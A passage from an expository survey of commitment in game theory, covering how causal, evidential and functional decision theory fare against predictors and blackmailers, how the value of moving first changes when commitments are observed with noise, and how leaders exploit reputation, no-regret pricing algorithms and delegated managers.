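EDT agents have a weakness of their own. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a rumour that an agent's house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and she expects the agent to pay, or the house has termites and she expects the agent not to pay, and the letter states this rule.

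An EDT agent that gets the letter pays, because paying would be strong evidence that its house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. Agents that pay have termites as often as agents that refuse, but they lose an extra $1,000 every time the house is clean. *Cheating Death in Damascus* shows that this kind of blackmailer makes no money from a CDT agent, the follower that a leader in the ultimatum game would like best.

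### Selling boxes to a causal agent

In the ultimatum game, a CDT follower gets less than it might have, but it still ends up with a dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case in which a CDT agent pays for a deal that leaves it worse off than if it had walked away.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all this. The box he buys contains $3 only if she was wrong, so it is worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. If he buys a box, he therefore loses an average of 25 cents to the seller.

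An EDT buyer sees this and buys nothing. A CDT buyer reasons that the boxes are already full or empty and asks how likely each is to be full. The seller must have expected him to buy the first box, the second box or nothing, and in each case at least one box is full. His probabilities for the two boxes being full must then add up to at least 100%, so he must think at least one of them is at least 50% likely to be full. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, and he buys it for $1.

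If he thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller expected him to buy the first box and a 40% chance that she expected him to buy the second, he buys the second and expects to gain 80 cents. As soon as he has paid, he realises that his choice is evidence about her prediction and that the box is probably empty, and he regrets buying it, as he knew in advance he would.

The case against CDT is stronger when the buyer foresees the sale. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday, and on Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to buy nothing on Tuesday. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so under CDT he pays the 20 cents. He loses money for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

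Any seller who predicts better than chance can profit by adjusting the prize. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer still expects at least $1.05 from the better-looking box, while the seller pays out 0.45 × $2.10, or about 95 cents, on average. If the buyer is a deterministic program whose code she has read, she is always right and keeps the whole dollar.

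The seller profits because the buyer treats her prediction as independent of the buyer's choice, although the two are correlated. Her advantage differs from the leader's in the earlier cases because she keeps her action secret, makes no demand, and needs no surplus to divide.

A buyer who chose by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict would get a full box half the time and gain 50 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that CDT in its usual form never gives an agent a reason to prefer the coin. The agent is at most indifferent between tossing it and picking a box directly, and an agent that breaks ties alphabetically remains predictable. The seller could also empty the boxes if she saw the buyer toss a coin.

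Other repairs change the theory. A buyer might add the rule that an act must still look best once he knows he is going to do it, but neither buying a box nor declining satisfies this rule. Or he might consider several sets of probabilities, including one in which the first box is probably empty and one in which the second is, and judge each purchase by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. He would then buy nothing, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So the seller can't exploit every causal agent, even if the argument is devastating to orthodox CDT, as Oesterheld and Conitzer believe. A leader who wants to rely on a follower's causal reasoning has to know which version of CDT the follower uses.

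### Could a causal agent change itself in time?

A CDT agent that knows a leader is about to read its code has a good reason to change that code. If the leader is a perfect predictor and the agent binds itself to refuse $1, the leader will demand $5 instead of $9. The agent would pay up to $4 to make this change, because it would cause the better demand. Once the leader has read the code, changing it can no longer improve the demand, so the agent would pay nothing. So, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it, a CDT agent should stop using CDT for future problems but keep using it for those already under way.

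In 2018, Michael Cohen, who agreed with MIRI about most other things, debated this online with Yudkowsky. Cohen thought that if people built a superintelligent CDT agent with the right goals, things would almost certainly go well, and he asked why anyone expected otherwise. Yudkowsky answered that an LDT agent could take nearly everything from it, for example by predictably refusing any offer below $9.99 in a $10 ultimatum game. The CDT agent proposes the split, but the LDT agent is the leader because it has fixed its reply in advance.

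Cohen asked whether the CDT agent could replace itself with something nobody could exploit, before any dangerous rival existed. Yudkowsky said it would not. Suppose it considers building a tough successor that never offers more than $5. It predicts that a future LDT rival, having worked out from general principles what CDT agents build, will refuse anything under $9.99 from such a successor. Building a tough successor would not cause the rival to reason differently. That successor would therefore get nothing, while one willing to offer $9.99 would get a cent, so the CDT agent builds the more pliable one. Yudkowsky called the result "Son-of-CDT" and said that it could lose everything as easily as its parent. He allowed that people might safely use a CDT agent for a limited task if it couldn't freely modify itself and considered only a narrow range of things.

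Cohen doubted that "Son-of-CDT" refers to any particular kind of agent. The successor a CDT agent builds depends on the rivals it expects. If an LDT rival would treat some possible successor fairly, the CDT agent will build that one. Cohen thought that if the rival would treat none of them fairly, it would have to mistreat every agent created after the first causal reasoner, and some humans have already been causal reasoners. He also argued that the first superintelligence could prevent any rival from appearing, though he admitted that this conceded a good deal of the original point. Linda Linsefors asked how the rival would know the successor's history. A successor that hid its origins, or left the rival unsure of them, would be hard to single out.

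Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if the CDT agent is certain of its LDT rival's policy, and it weakens quickly with doubt. Refusing the $5 from a tough successor costs the rival $5, so the CDT agent may reasonably doubt that it would refuse. If the agent thinks the rival would accept with probability p, a tough successor earns it $5p on average and a pliable one earns it one cent, so it should build the tough one if p is above 0.2%. If the rival insists on only $9, the pliable successor earns $1 and the threshold rises to 20%. The rival can thus take nearly everything only if the CDT agent has almost no doubt that it would refuse an even split. Otherwise, it has to leave the CDT agent more.

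### Whether being exploited is irrational

Yudkowsky and Soares count these losses as evidence against CDT. They argue that if an agent would want to bind itself to a reply, it is rational to give that reply even without binding itself. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* likewise treats refusing low offers as part of a reputation for acting rationally. On this view, Schelling's bargainers don't need to be irrational to gain from seeming stubborn or reckless.

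Many philosophers disagree. Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who knows that nothing like this will ever happen again. An FDT agent refuses, because agents who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since the person has already been threatened and can't change that. He grants that it can be better to be an irrational agent, but denies that this makes the irrational act right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar position on Newcomb's problem, that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational.

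Schwarz also disputes that FDT agents do better. Someone who has already received the blackmail letter does far better by paying. FDT agents may do better overall if we count the letters they never receive, but this depends on the environment, and one that punished FDT agents would reverse the result. An engineer building an agent for a world like ours could instead give a CDT agent some pride and concern for others.

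Both sides of this dispute agree that a selfish CDT agent will pay the blackmailer and accept the $1. The leader relies only on that prediction, so it doesn't need to settle the dispute.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, questions how much an agent would gain by switching to FDT or something like it. People often suggest that such an agent should insist on a fair share and reject unfair offers. DiGiovanni points out that this works only if the other side adapts to the agent's demands, while the agent refuses to adapt to theirs. The other side may refuse for the same reason, and then both get nothing, whatever theories they follow. Even two agents that endorse FDT may model the situation differently or give weight to different evidence, so neither can assume that its own choice to be fair settles what the other will do.

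DiGiovanni adds that CDT agents can also make commitments, and can cooperate by reading each other's code. For example, a program might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma only if the other program's code is identical to its own. A commenter objected that a CDT agent that commits to act like an LDT agent has in effect become one. DiGiovanni replied that the two still behave differently when nobody can observe the commitment and respond to it, and that he saw no strong pressure on agents to adopt LDT in those cases. He also notes that some reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train a system by rewarding it, end up making the choices CDT recommends in problems like Newcomb's.

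## How the follower comes to know of the commitment

A causal follower gives way once it knows the leader's commitment is real. In the examples so far, the follower saw exactly what the leader had done and paid nothing to find out. Real followers may misread the leader's act, see only part of it, or have to infer it from the leader's past behavior.

### A small chance of error

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that the advantage of moving first disappears if the follower observes the leader's act with even a slight error. Conitzer's two-by-two game shows why. The follower does best by answering U with L and D with R, so a leader who visibly commits to D gets 2, while one who can't commit plays U and gets 1.

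Suppose the leader still moves first and cannot change its move, but the follower receives a report of that move, and the report is wrong 5% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will play D, it treats a report of U as an error and still plays R. The leader can predict that the follower will play R whatever the report says, so it plays U and gets 3.

The follower can foresee this too, so it can't keep expecting D. If it expects U instead, it dismisses any report of D as an error and plays L, and the leader can do no better than U. This is the only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, and the leader gets 1, the same as if it had not moved first. The argument holds even if the report is wrong only once in a million times.

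Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, trace the result to the follower's certainty. A follower that already knows what the leader will do learns nothing from the report and ignores it, so the leader has no reason to influence the report. They doubt that real followers are ever so sure, because followers may not know the leader's goals, beliefs or rationality. They cite Giovanni Maggi (1999), whose model gives the leader private information that affects what it wants to do, such as its own costs. The follower then can't predict the leader's act exactly, so it pays attention to the report, and most of the leader's advantage returns.

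### The equilibrium with occasional cheating

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997), van Damme and Hurkens reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the commitment outcome when the error in the follower's observation is small.

With a 5% error, the leader in this equilibrium plays D 95% of the time and U 5% of the time. When the follower hears U, it is equally likely that the leader played U and the report is right (0.05 × 0.95) or that the leader played D and the report is wrong (0.95 × 0.05). The follower is therefore indifferent between L and R. When it hears D, it is more than 99% sure that the leader played D, and it plays R.

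The follower must respond to a report of U in a way that leaves the leader willing to play either action. Since U gives the leader 1 more than D against either reply, and R is worth 2 more to the leader than L, playing D must raise the chance of R by exactly 50 percentage points. If the follower always answered a report of U with L, playing D would raise the chance of R by 90 points, and the leader would never play U. The follower therefore answers a report of U with L about 56% of the time and R about 44%. The leader gets about 1.94 on average, nearly the 2 it would get if the follower saw its action perfectly.

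Oechssler and Schlag's *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) gives formulas for the equilibria of this game at any level of error. We used them to calculate the figures below. The last column shows what the leader would get by always playing D against a follower that believed every report.

| Chance that the report is wrong | Leader plays U | Follower answers a report of U with R | Leader's average | Leader's average from D if the follower trusts every report |
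|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 49% | 1.99 | 1.98 |
| 5% | 5% | 44% | 1.94 | 1.90 |
| 10% | 10% | 38% | 1.88 | 1.80 |
| 20% | 20% | 17% | 1.67 | 1.60 |

This equilibrium exists only if the error is below 25%. With a larger error, playing D can't raise the chance of R by one half, even if the follower believes every report.

The game also has a third equilibrium, close to the one without commitment. With a 5% error, the leader plays U 95% of the time and gets about 1.06. So the leader may keep almost all of its advantage or almost none, depending on what the players expect of each other. The mixed equilibrium also survives in larger games, though less reliably. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, find that, except in games with accidental payoff ties, at least one outcome of the game without errors has an equilibrium close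 to it when errors are small.

### Which equilibrium to expect

Van Damme and Hurkens use a theory for choosing among equilibria to select the one that gives the leader 1.94. Oechssler and Schlag study which equilibrium players would reach by gradual learning, and their results are mostly unfavourable to the leader.

In evolutionary models, large groups of leaders and followers play each other repeatedly and adjust their strategies. In the most common model, strategies that earn more than the average spread. The equilibrium in which the leader gets 1 then attracts any group that starts near it, however small the error in what the follower observes. Groups that start near the equilibrium in which the leader gets 1.94 can circle around it without settling there, because the leader wants to be unpredictable to the follower, as in matching pennies. In a slightly different version of the model,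 they do settle.

In models where a limited number of players occasionally try something at random, they nearly always end up where the leader gets 1, provided each group has more members than 1 divided by the chance of error. With a 5% chance of error, 21 members are enough. The only kind of learning that reliably leads to the equilibrium worth 1.94 has players move steadily toward the best response to what everyone else is currently doing. Oechssler and Schlag consider it somewhat unrealistic to assume that players know so much.

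In *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, Kim objects to an earlier step, the follower's belief that an unlikely report must be wrong. Suppose an employer expects a worker to make a certain effort, and the result falls short with probability 0.0001 if he does. On the standard definition of equilibrium, an employer who sees the shortfall must still believe that the worker made the effort, but Kim thinks it more reasonable to suspect that he didn't. Kim proposes that a follower need not stick to its expectation if that expectation made the report very unlikely. In Conitzer's game, suppose the follower adopts this rule and distrusts its expectation after any report that had a 5% chance or less. It could then believe a report of U and play L. If it did, the leader would get 1.90 from D and only 1.10 from U, so it would play D.

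The experiments so far suggest that the leader keeps the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested three variants of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality. Experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted, and the results gave some support to the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour. The published paper of the same title (2000) covers four variants and again finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

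According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, followers in these experiments tended to ignore small errors in the signal and best-respond to what it showed. Leaders exploited this by often choosing the action they would have committed to if followers could observe it perfectly. Müller (1999), in *The quality of the signal matters*, attributes the result to the signal's quality rather than to knowing who physically moves first.

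These followers were not quite best-responders. Against a leader who always plays D, a follower that trusts a report with a 5% error rate earns 0.95 on average, while one that always plays R earns 1. Trusting the report is a small mistake that benefits the leader, because it gives the leader a reason to play D. A leader whose acts are hard to see may therefore prefer a slightly credulous follower to one that calculates perfectly.

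### Reports that never arrive and reports that cost money

Errors do more damage than missing reports. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's main example, the follower either sees the leader's act exactly or sees nothing, and the leader doesn't know which has happened, though the follower does.

In Conitzer's game, suppose the follower sees the leader's act with probability p, and otherwise expects D and plays R. The leader gets 2 from D. From U it gets 1 if the follower sees it and 3 if not, an average of 3 − 2p. D is at least as good if p is one half or more, so the leader can keep the whole value of its commitment even if the follower misses it 49% of the time. But if the follower instead gets a report that is wrong even one time in a million, the equilibrium in which the leader simply plays D no longer exists, because the follower can dismiss a report of U as a mistake, which it couldn't do if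 it had seen U for certain.

In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, which has different payoffs, the follower must see the leader's act at least three-quarters of the time for the leader to keep its full advantage. They report that leaders in experiments gained more as the chance of being seen rose, roughly as theory predicts.

Charging the follower for an accurate report causes the same problem as an error in the report. If the follower is certain that the leader will play D, it has no reason to pay even a cent to check, so the leader can play U unnoticed. Felix Várdy (2004), whose work Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer discuss, showed that the leader loses its entire advantage in every equilibrium where neither player randomizes, but that a mixed equilibrium preserves all of it when the fee is small enough.

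Suppose looking costs the follower 0.01. The leader plays U 1% of the time, so a follower that plays R without looking also loses 0.01 on average and is willing to do either. If the follower looks half the time, the leader gets 2 from D and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 from U, so the leader is willing to play both. If the follower looked less often, the leader would do better by playing U.

This solution doesn't work in the quantity market, because the leading firm has a single most profitable output whatever the chance that the follower looks, so it doesn't randomize. The follower can work out that output, so it never pays to look. The leader then earns $16, as it would if both firms chose at the same time, instead of $18. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that the same happens in standard markets where firms compete on price. It also finds that the value of commitment returns if the players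 are only boundedly rational, for example if they choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

### Odds seen through a sample

If the leader commits to choosing its actions with certain probabilities, the follower has to estimate those probabilities by watching. An attacker who counts the guards' visits to a terminal may miscount or happen to watch in an unusual week. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower that watches a limited number of the leader's actions, takes the frequencies it sees as the true probabilities, and plays its best response to them.

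In Conitzer's game, the leader does best by committing to play U just under 50% of the time, which earns it nearly 2.5. Suppose the follower has watched 25 independent draws and plays L if U came up at least 13 times. The leader's average payoff is then the probability that it plays U plus twice the probability that the follower plays R.

| Leader's chance of playing U | Chance that the follower plays R | Leader's average |
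|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 99.7% | 2.24 |
| 30% | 98.3% | 2.27 |
| 40% | 84.6% | 2.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.50 |

A leader that plays U half the time gets only 1.5, less than it would get by always playing D. More observations hardly help it, because the sample shows a majority of U about half the time whether it has 25 draws or 25,000. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this happens whenever a leader with two actions does best to randomize and its payoff drops suddenly at the odds at which the follower switches actions.

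The leader can solve the problem by playing U less often. With 25 observations, it does best at about 30%, where the follower misjudges the leader less than 2% of the time. With more observations, the leader can safely move closer to 50%, and its payoff approaches 2.5. Muthukumar and Sahai prove a similar result for larger games, provided the follower has seen enough actions compared with the number the leader can choose from. In their simulations of random security games with five targets, odds adjusted in this way did much better on average than the textbook odds, even after a very large number of observations.

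A leader could instead hope that the follower will misread the sample in the leader's favour. When one player's gain is the other's loss, any mistake by the follower helps the leader. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples of such a game, the leader's payoff rises from one half to three-quarters if the follower sees only one action. They also prove that, in every game they study, the most the leader can gain this way over its Stackelberg payoff shrinks toward zero as the follower sees more actions.

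The follower may also see only part of the leader's plan. For example, an attacker might be able to count uniformed officers at an airport but not those in plain clothes. The defender can then commit only to what the attacker can see, which places the game between the Stackelberg model and simultaneous play. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer 2016) studies such games.

### Reputation instead of a binding device

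Counting the leader's past actions helps a follower only if the leader will keep acting the same way. Muthukumar and Sahai assume that the follower believes this. Schelling's bargainers used bets, agents and principles to make their commitments believable, but a leader that faces one follower after another may need none of these.

Economists first studied this kind of reputation with a chain store that fights every new competitor, although each fight costs it more than sharing the market. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalized the idea in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). A long-lived leader plays the same game against a series of followers, each of whom plays once, knows the leader's past actions, and chooses a best response. The followers think there is a small chance that the leader always plays the action it would most like to commit to.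 Fudenberg and Levine proved that in every equilibrium, a patient enough leader gets close to the payoff that commitment would bring, even if it is free to choose any action in each round.

The proof counts how many times followers can doubt the leader. Suppose that in Conitzer's game the followers start with a 1% belief that the leader is a committed type that always plays D, and an ordinary leader imitates that type. A follower answers with L only if it thinks the chance of D is at most 50%. When the leader then plays D, later followers have seen a move that the committed type was certain to make but that they had thought at most 50% likely. By Bayes' rule, their belief in the committed type at least doubles.

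The belief at least doubles in each such round, so after six it has risen from 1% to at least 64%, and from then on every follower expects D and plays R. The leader gets 0 in at most six rounds and 2 in all the others. If it values each round at 99% of the round before, its average payoff is at least 2 × 0.99⁶, or about 1.88, even if all six bad rounds come first. An ordinary leader can always choose this plan, so no equilibrium can give it less.

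This works even if the followers start out thinking it very unlikely that the leader is committed. If they give it a one-in-a-million chance, they can doubt the leader at most 19 times, and its average payoff is still at least 1.65. Patience matters more than the starting belief. With a starting belief of 1%, a leader that values each round at only 90% of the one before is guaranteed about 1.06, hardly more than the 1 it gets without any commitment.

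This small doubt also removes the certainty behind Bagwell's argument. A follower unsure which type of leader it faces has a reason to pay attention to what the leader did. In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to reputations for choosing actions at random with fixed probabilities, and to followers that see the leader's actions imperfectly.

Each follower in the theorem plays only once. It loses by refusing to go along with a leader it believes, and it gains nothing from trying to influence the leader's later behavior. If the same follower came back every round, it might refuse for a while to get better terms, and the leader could no longer count its losses in this way.

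### Followers that learn

A follower can also play every round without planning ahead. Many pricing and bidding programs adjust their choices to what has worked before. Computer scientists judge such programs by their regret, which is how much more the program would have earned by playing the single best action in every round. A program is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game goes on.

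Yuan Deng, Jon Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader who knows the game can get nearly its Stackelberg payoff from such a follower by repeatedly playing the right odds, without binding itself or announcing anything. In Conitzer's game, suppose the leader plays U 45% of the time for a million rounds. R then earns the follower 0.10 more per round than L, so each play of L adds 0.10 to the follower's regret. If its total regret is at most 1,000, it can play L in at most 10,000 rounds, or 1% of them, and the leader averages at least 2.43 per round.

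The leader shouldn't move much closer to 50%. At 49%, the follower loses only 0.02 per round by playing L, so the same regret allows 50,000 rounds of L, and the leader is guaranteed only 2.39. A margin is necessary because a learner is slow to notice small differences. The leader also needed one against the follower that watched 25 draws.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan also show that a leader can sometimes get more than its Stackelberg payoff against algorithms that nearly always pick the action with the best average record, as many popular no-regret algorithms do. Because the average includes old rounds, these algorithms adjust slowly when the leader changes its play, and the leader can exploit the delay. The following game is an example, with payoffs chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

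| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y | Follower plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 0, 0.1 | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **Leader plays B** | 0, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The leader wants to play B against Z. But if it commits to playing B more than half the time, the follower plays Y. If the leader plays B half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average against Z. Its Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

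Suppose the leader plays A for 500 rounds and then B for 500 rounds against a follower that picks the action with the best total so far. The follower plays X during the first half, after which the totals are 50 for X, 0 for Z and −500 for Y. When the leader changes to B, X's total falls by 1 per round and drops below Z's after 50 rounds. Y's total rises by 1 per round but reaches 0 only at the end of the game. The follower therefore plays Z for about 450 rounds, and the leader gets 1 in each of them, an average of about 0.45 per round over the whole game.

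The follower has no regret by the usual measure, because playing any single action for all 1,000 rounds would not have earned more than its total of 0. It earned 50 in the first half, lost 50 after the leader changed, and then got nothing from Z. Always playing Y or always playing Z would also have earned 0, and always playing X would have lost 450. Yet the follower would have earned 450 more by playing Y in the 450 rounds when it played Z.

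Swap regret measures mistakes of this kind by checking, for each action separately, whether the learner would have done better by always playing some other action in its place. Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that a leader can't get noticeably more than its Stackelberg payoff against a follower whose swap regret per round shrinks to zero. In the rounds when such a follower plays Z, the leader's mix of A and B must make Z close to a best response. The leader therefore earns about what it would have earned in those rounds by committing to that mix, and the same holds for the follower's other actions.

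A follower with only two actions is safe with ordinary no-regret learning. Its only alternative to R is L, so it can tell whether it should have swapped R for L by comparing its record with always playing L. In Conitzer's game, a leader who played D for the first half of the rounds and U for the second would get 2 per round and then 3, an average of 2.5, which is its Stackelberg payoff.

Later work asks which algorithm a player should use if it will face leaders of this kind. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and Jon Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, find that some of the best-known no-regret algorithms are poor choices, because another algorithm does at least as well against every kind of leader and much better against some. No algorithm improves on a no-swap-regret algorithm in this way, but a learner using one may still earn very little,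 since it lets the leader get its full Stackelberg payoff.

The leader in these results knows the follower's payoffs. *Is Knowledge Power?* (2024), by Nivasini Ananthakrishnan, Nika Haghtalab and colleagues, studies repeated games in which both players choose learning algorithms, but one knows the game fully and the other only partly. There is always an equilibrium in which the informed player gets its Stackelberg payoff, but in some games there is no equilibrium in which the less informed player gets its own Stackelberg payoff. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs may therefore be unable to learn enough from repeated play alone to benefit from commitment.

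### Leading a pricing algorithm

Two sellers offer the same good, which costs them nothing, to buyers who will each pay up to $10 and buy from whoever is cheaper. If both sellers set prices at the same time, they undercut each other until the price is close to zero. Suppose instead that one seller sets its prices with a no-regret algorithm, and the second draws its price each day from a fixed probability distribution. The second seller charges more than x dollars with probability 3.68/x, for any x between $3.68 and $10, and charges exactly $10 about 36.8% of the time.

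If the algorithm charges x, it sells with probability 3.68/x and earns $3.68 on average, whatever x it picks in that range. The other seller can change the odds very slightly to make a price just under $10 the algorithm's best choice, and the algorithm will learn to charge that almost every day. It sells on the 36.8% of days when its rival charges $10. On the other days the rival sells, at an average price of about $5.82. Both sellers earn about $3.68 per buyer, and buyers pay $7.36 on average for a good that would be nearly free under competition.

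The seller with the algorithm chose it first but is the follower, because the algorithm responds to the rival's odds. The rival's commitment is unconditional rather than a threat, since it would set the same odds even if the algorithm undercut it every day. The follower gains from this commitment, as firms that compete on price usually do.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves, much more generally, that prices stay far above the competitive level whichever no-regret algorithm the first seller uses, as long as the second seller earns at least what it would by choosing prices at random. The second seller therefore doesn't need to find the best odds or know much about the algorithm. Economists usually explain high prices among competitors by threats to punish whoever cuts prices, or by a seller's failure to maximize profit. Here both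 sellers pursue their own profit and neither punishes the other, so a regulator who looked only for threats would miss the cause.

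## What happens when the follower resists or commits too

Once a best-responder learns of a binding commitment, it can only choose the best option the leader has left it. To get more, it has to act before the leader is bound. Schelling gives this advice to anyone who expects a threat. Showing disbelief, being stubborn or not answering the door may stop a rival from making a threat, but these tactics don't help once the rival has committed to carrying it out.

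### Getting in first

In Schelling's view, the best defence against a threat is to do what it would forbid before anyone makes it. In his game between North and East, North doesn't move because East has committed to retaliate if he does. If North moves before East commits, retaliating would hurt East and could no longer stop the move, so East does not retaliate.

A player who can't act yet can bind himself to act later. A police officer who writes the licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver can no longer bargain over the ticket. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the lock, and Yale did not let instructors change a recorded grade. An invading army can send ahead a force too small to win but too conspicuous to withdraw, and then prepare the main attack without fearing a threat meant to deter it.

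A follower can also resist by being hard to reach. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. Schelling suggested that a law confining a kidnap victim's friends and relatives would make ransom hard to collect, though he admitted it might be impractical. Negotiators can protect themselves in a milder way by limiting the agenda. If their instructions cover only tariffs on cheese and cars, the other side can't extract a concession by threatening a tariff on something else.

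Insurance can make a threat harmless to the person insured. When two drivers compete for the right of way, the first to become visibly insured against every loss no longer has a reason to avoid a crash. The other driver can't do the same, because no company would insure her once he is insured. A follower may also convince the leader that it is too stubborn or too dim to respond to a threat. Real ignorance is more convincing than pretending, but if the leader commits anyway, both lose.

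The follower doesn't have to fully convince the leader that it will ignore any commitment. In the quantity market, a leader who thinks this is 60% likely will neither commit to 6 units nor threaten to flood the market, so the follower earns $16 instead of $9 or almost nothing.

### Sending someone who won't give way

A follower that would always give in can appoint an agent with different incentives to act on its behalf. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study firms whose owners want profit but can pay their managers partly for sales. The managers then choose quantities simultaneously, each knowing the other's contract.

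Suppose a unit costs $4 to make and the price is $16 minus $1 for every unit sold. If both managers maximize profit, the outputs and profits are the same as in the earlier quantity market. Suppose instead that one owner pays her manager to maximize one quarter of profit plus three quarters of sales revenue. The manager then treats each unit as if it cost only $1, so he sells more. His rival expects this and cuts back, and that owner gets the Stackelberg leader's profit even though neither manager moves first.

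The other owner can respond with a similar contract. The formulas in Fershtman and Judd give the following results for this market.

| Contracts | Outputs | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers maximize profit | 4 and 4 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| Only the first manager is paid for sales | 6 and 3 | $18.00 | $9.00 |
| The second owner replies with her best contract | 5.25 and 4.5 | $11.81 | $10.13 |
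| Both owners choose contracts at once | 4.8 and 4.8 | $11.52 | $11.52 |

By replying, the second owner recovers only $1.13 of the $7 she lost, but she costs the first owner more than $6. An owner who expected this reply would not have started. If both owners choose their contracts at the same time, however, each chooses to pay for sales, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Firms that compete on price instead pay their managers to keep sales low, because a higher price encourages the rival to raise its own.

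Like any commitment, the contract works only if the rival knows about it. Otherwise, both firms go back to making 4 units. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, finds that secret contracts can't serve as commitments if some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent and the agent has the same preferences over income and effort as the employer. When those conditions fail, as Katz thinks they typically will, even secret terms meant only to motivate or insure the agent may commit him in dealings with others.

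The outcome is harder to predict when several players send delegates. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites earlier work showing that a wide range of outcomes can then be equilibria, even if the game is played only once.

### Pretending to want something else

If a leader learns the follower's payoffs by watching how it replies, the follower can reply as if it wanted something else.

In Conitzer's two-by-two game, a leader who knows the true payoffs plays U just under half the time, and the follower gets about 0.5. Suppose the follower instead behaves as if L were worth 100 to it whenever the leader plays U. It then seems willing to play R only if the leader plays U less than 1% of the time. The leader still prefers R, so it plays D more than 99% of the time and gets about 2.01 instead of 2.5. The follower gets about 0.99, almost the most it can get. R is its true best response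 to D, so it doesn't have to act against its own interests at the end.

Jiarui Gan and colleagues (2019) showed that attackers in security games can manipulate a learning defender by responding as if they had different payoffs. The defender normally ends up with the strategy that has the best worst-case payoff, which it could have found without learning anything about the attacker. Georgios Birmpas and colleagues (2020) showed that a follower can always compute an optimal or near-optimal set of false payoffs to use.

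A CDT follower has good reason to misrepresent its payoffs, because its early replies cause the leader's later demands. Suppose a leader offers it $1 of $10 in each of five trial rounds and then fixes one demand for the next hundred rounds. Refusing costs the follower $5 during the trial. If this persuades the leader to demand $5 instead of $9 afterward, the follower gains $400. A leader can protect itself by learning the payoffs some other way, for example from the follower's code. Gan and colleagues also propose that the leader commit in advance to how it will use what it learns, so that the follower no longer gains by lying.

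### When the letters cross

These defences leave one player free to respond, but both players may commit. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by post. A commitment binds the sender when he signs the letter, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. By then she may have signed her own letter, and if the two demands are incompatible, there is no deal.

Suppose two players are dividing $10. If only one commits to demanding $9, that player gets $9 and the other gets $1. If neither commits, each gets $5, and if both commit, they get nothing. A player who thinks the other will commit with probability p expects 9 × (1 − p) dollars from committing and p + 5 × (1 − p) from waiting. Committing is better if p is below 4/5.

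The game has two equilibria in which one player commits and the other waits, but its rules don't determine which player should wait. The natural equilibrium to examine is therefore the symmetric one, in which each commits with probability 4/5. They deadlock 64% of the time and earn $1.80 each on average, although they could have had $5 each.

If each player can commit only to a demand of d dollars, between 5 and 10, each commits with probability (d − 5)/5 in this equilibrium, so commitment is more likely when the possible demand is larger.

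| Demand | Chance that each commits | Chance of deadlock | Each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 20% | 4% | $4.80 |
| $7 | 40% | 16% | $4.20 |
| $8 | 60% | 36% | $3.20 |
| $9 | 80% | 64% | $1.80 |

Harsher commitments would be worth more to a player who alone could make them, but they leave both players poorer if both can commit. When only the opponent can commit and demands $9, the other player gets $1. If that player can commit too, their expected payoff rises only to $1.80, while the opponent's falls from $9 to $1.80.

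When both players could commit, uneven communication can settle which one does. If everyone knows that one player can't receive messages, no message can deter her from committing, so the other player has to refrain. Schelling adds that a player may benefit from not understanding how the other side makes its commitments, if the other side knows she doesn't understand.

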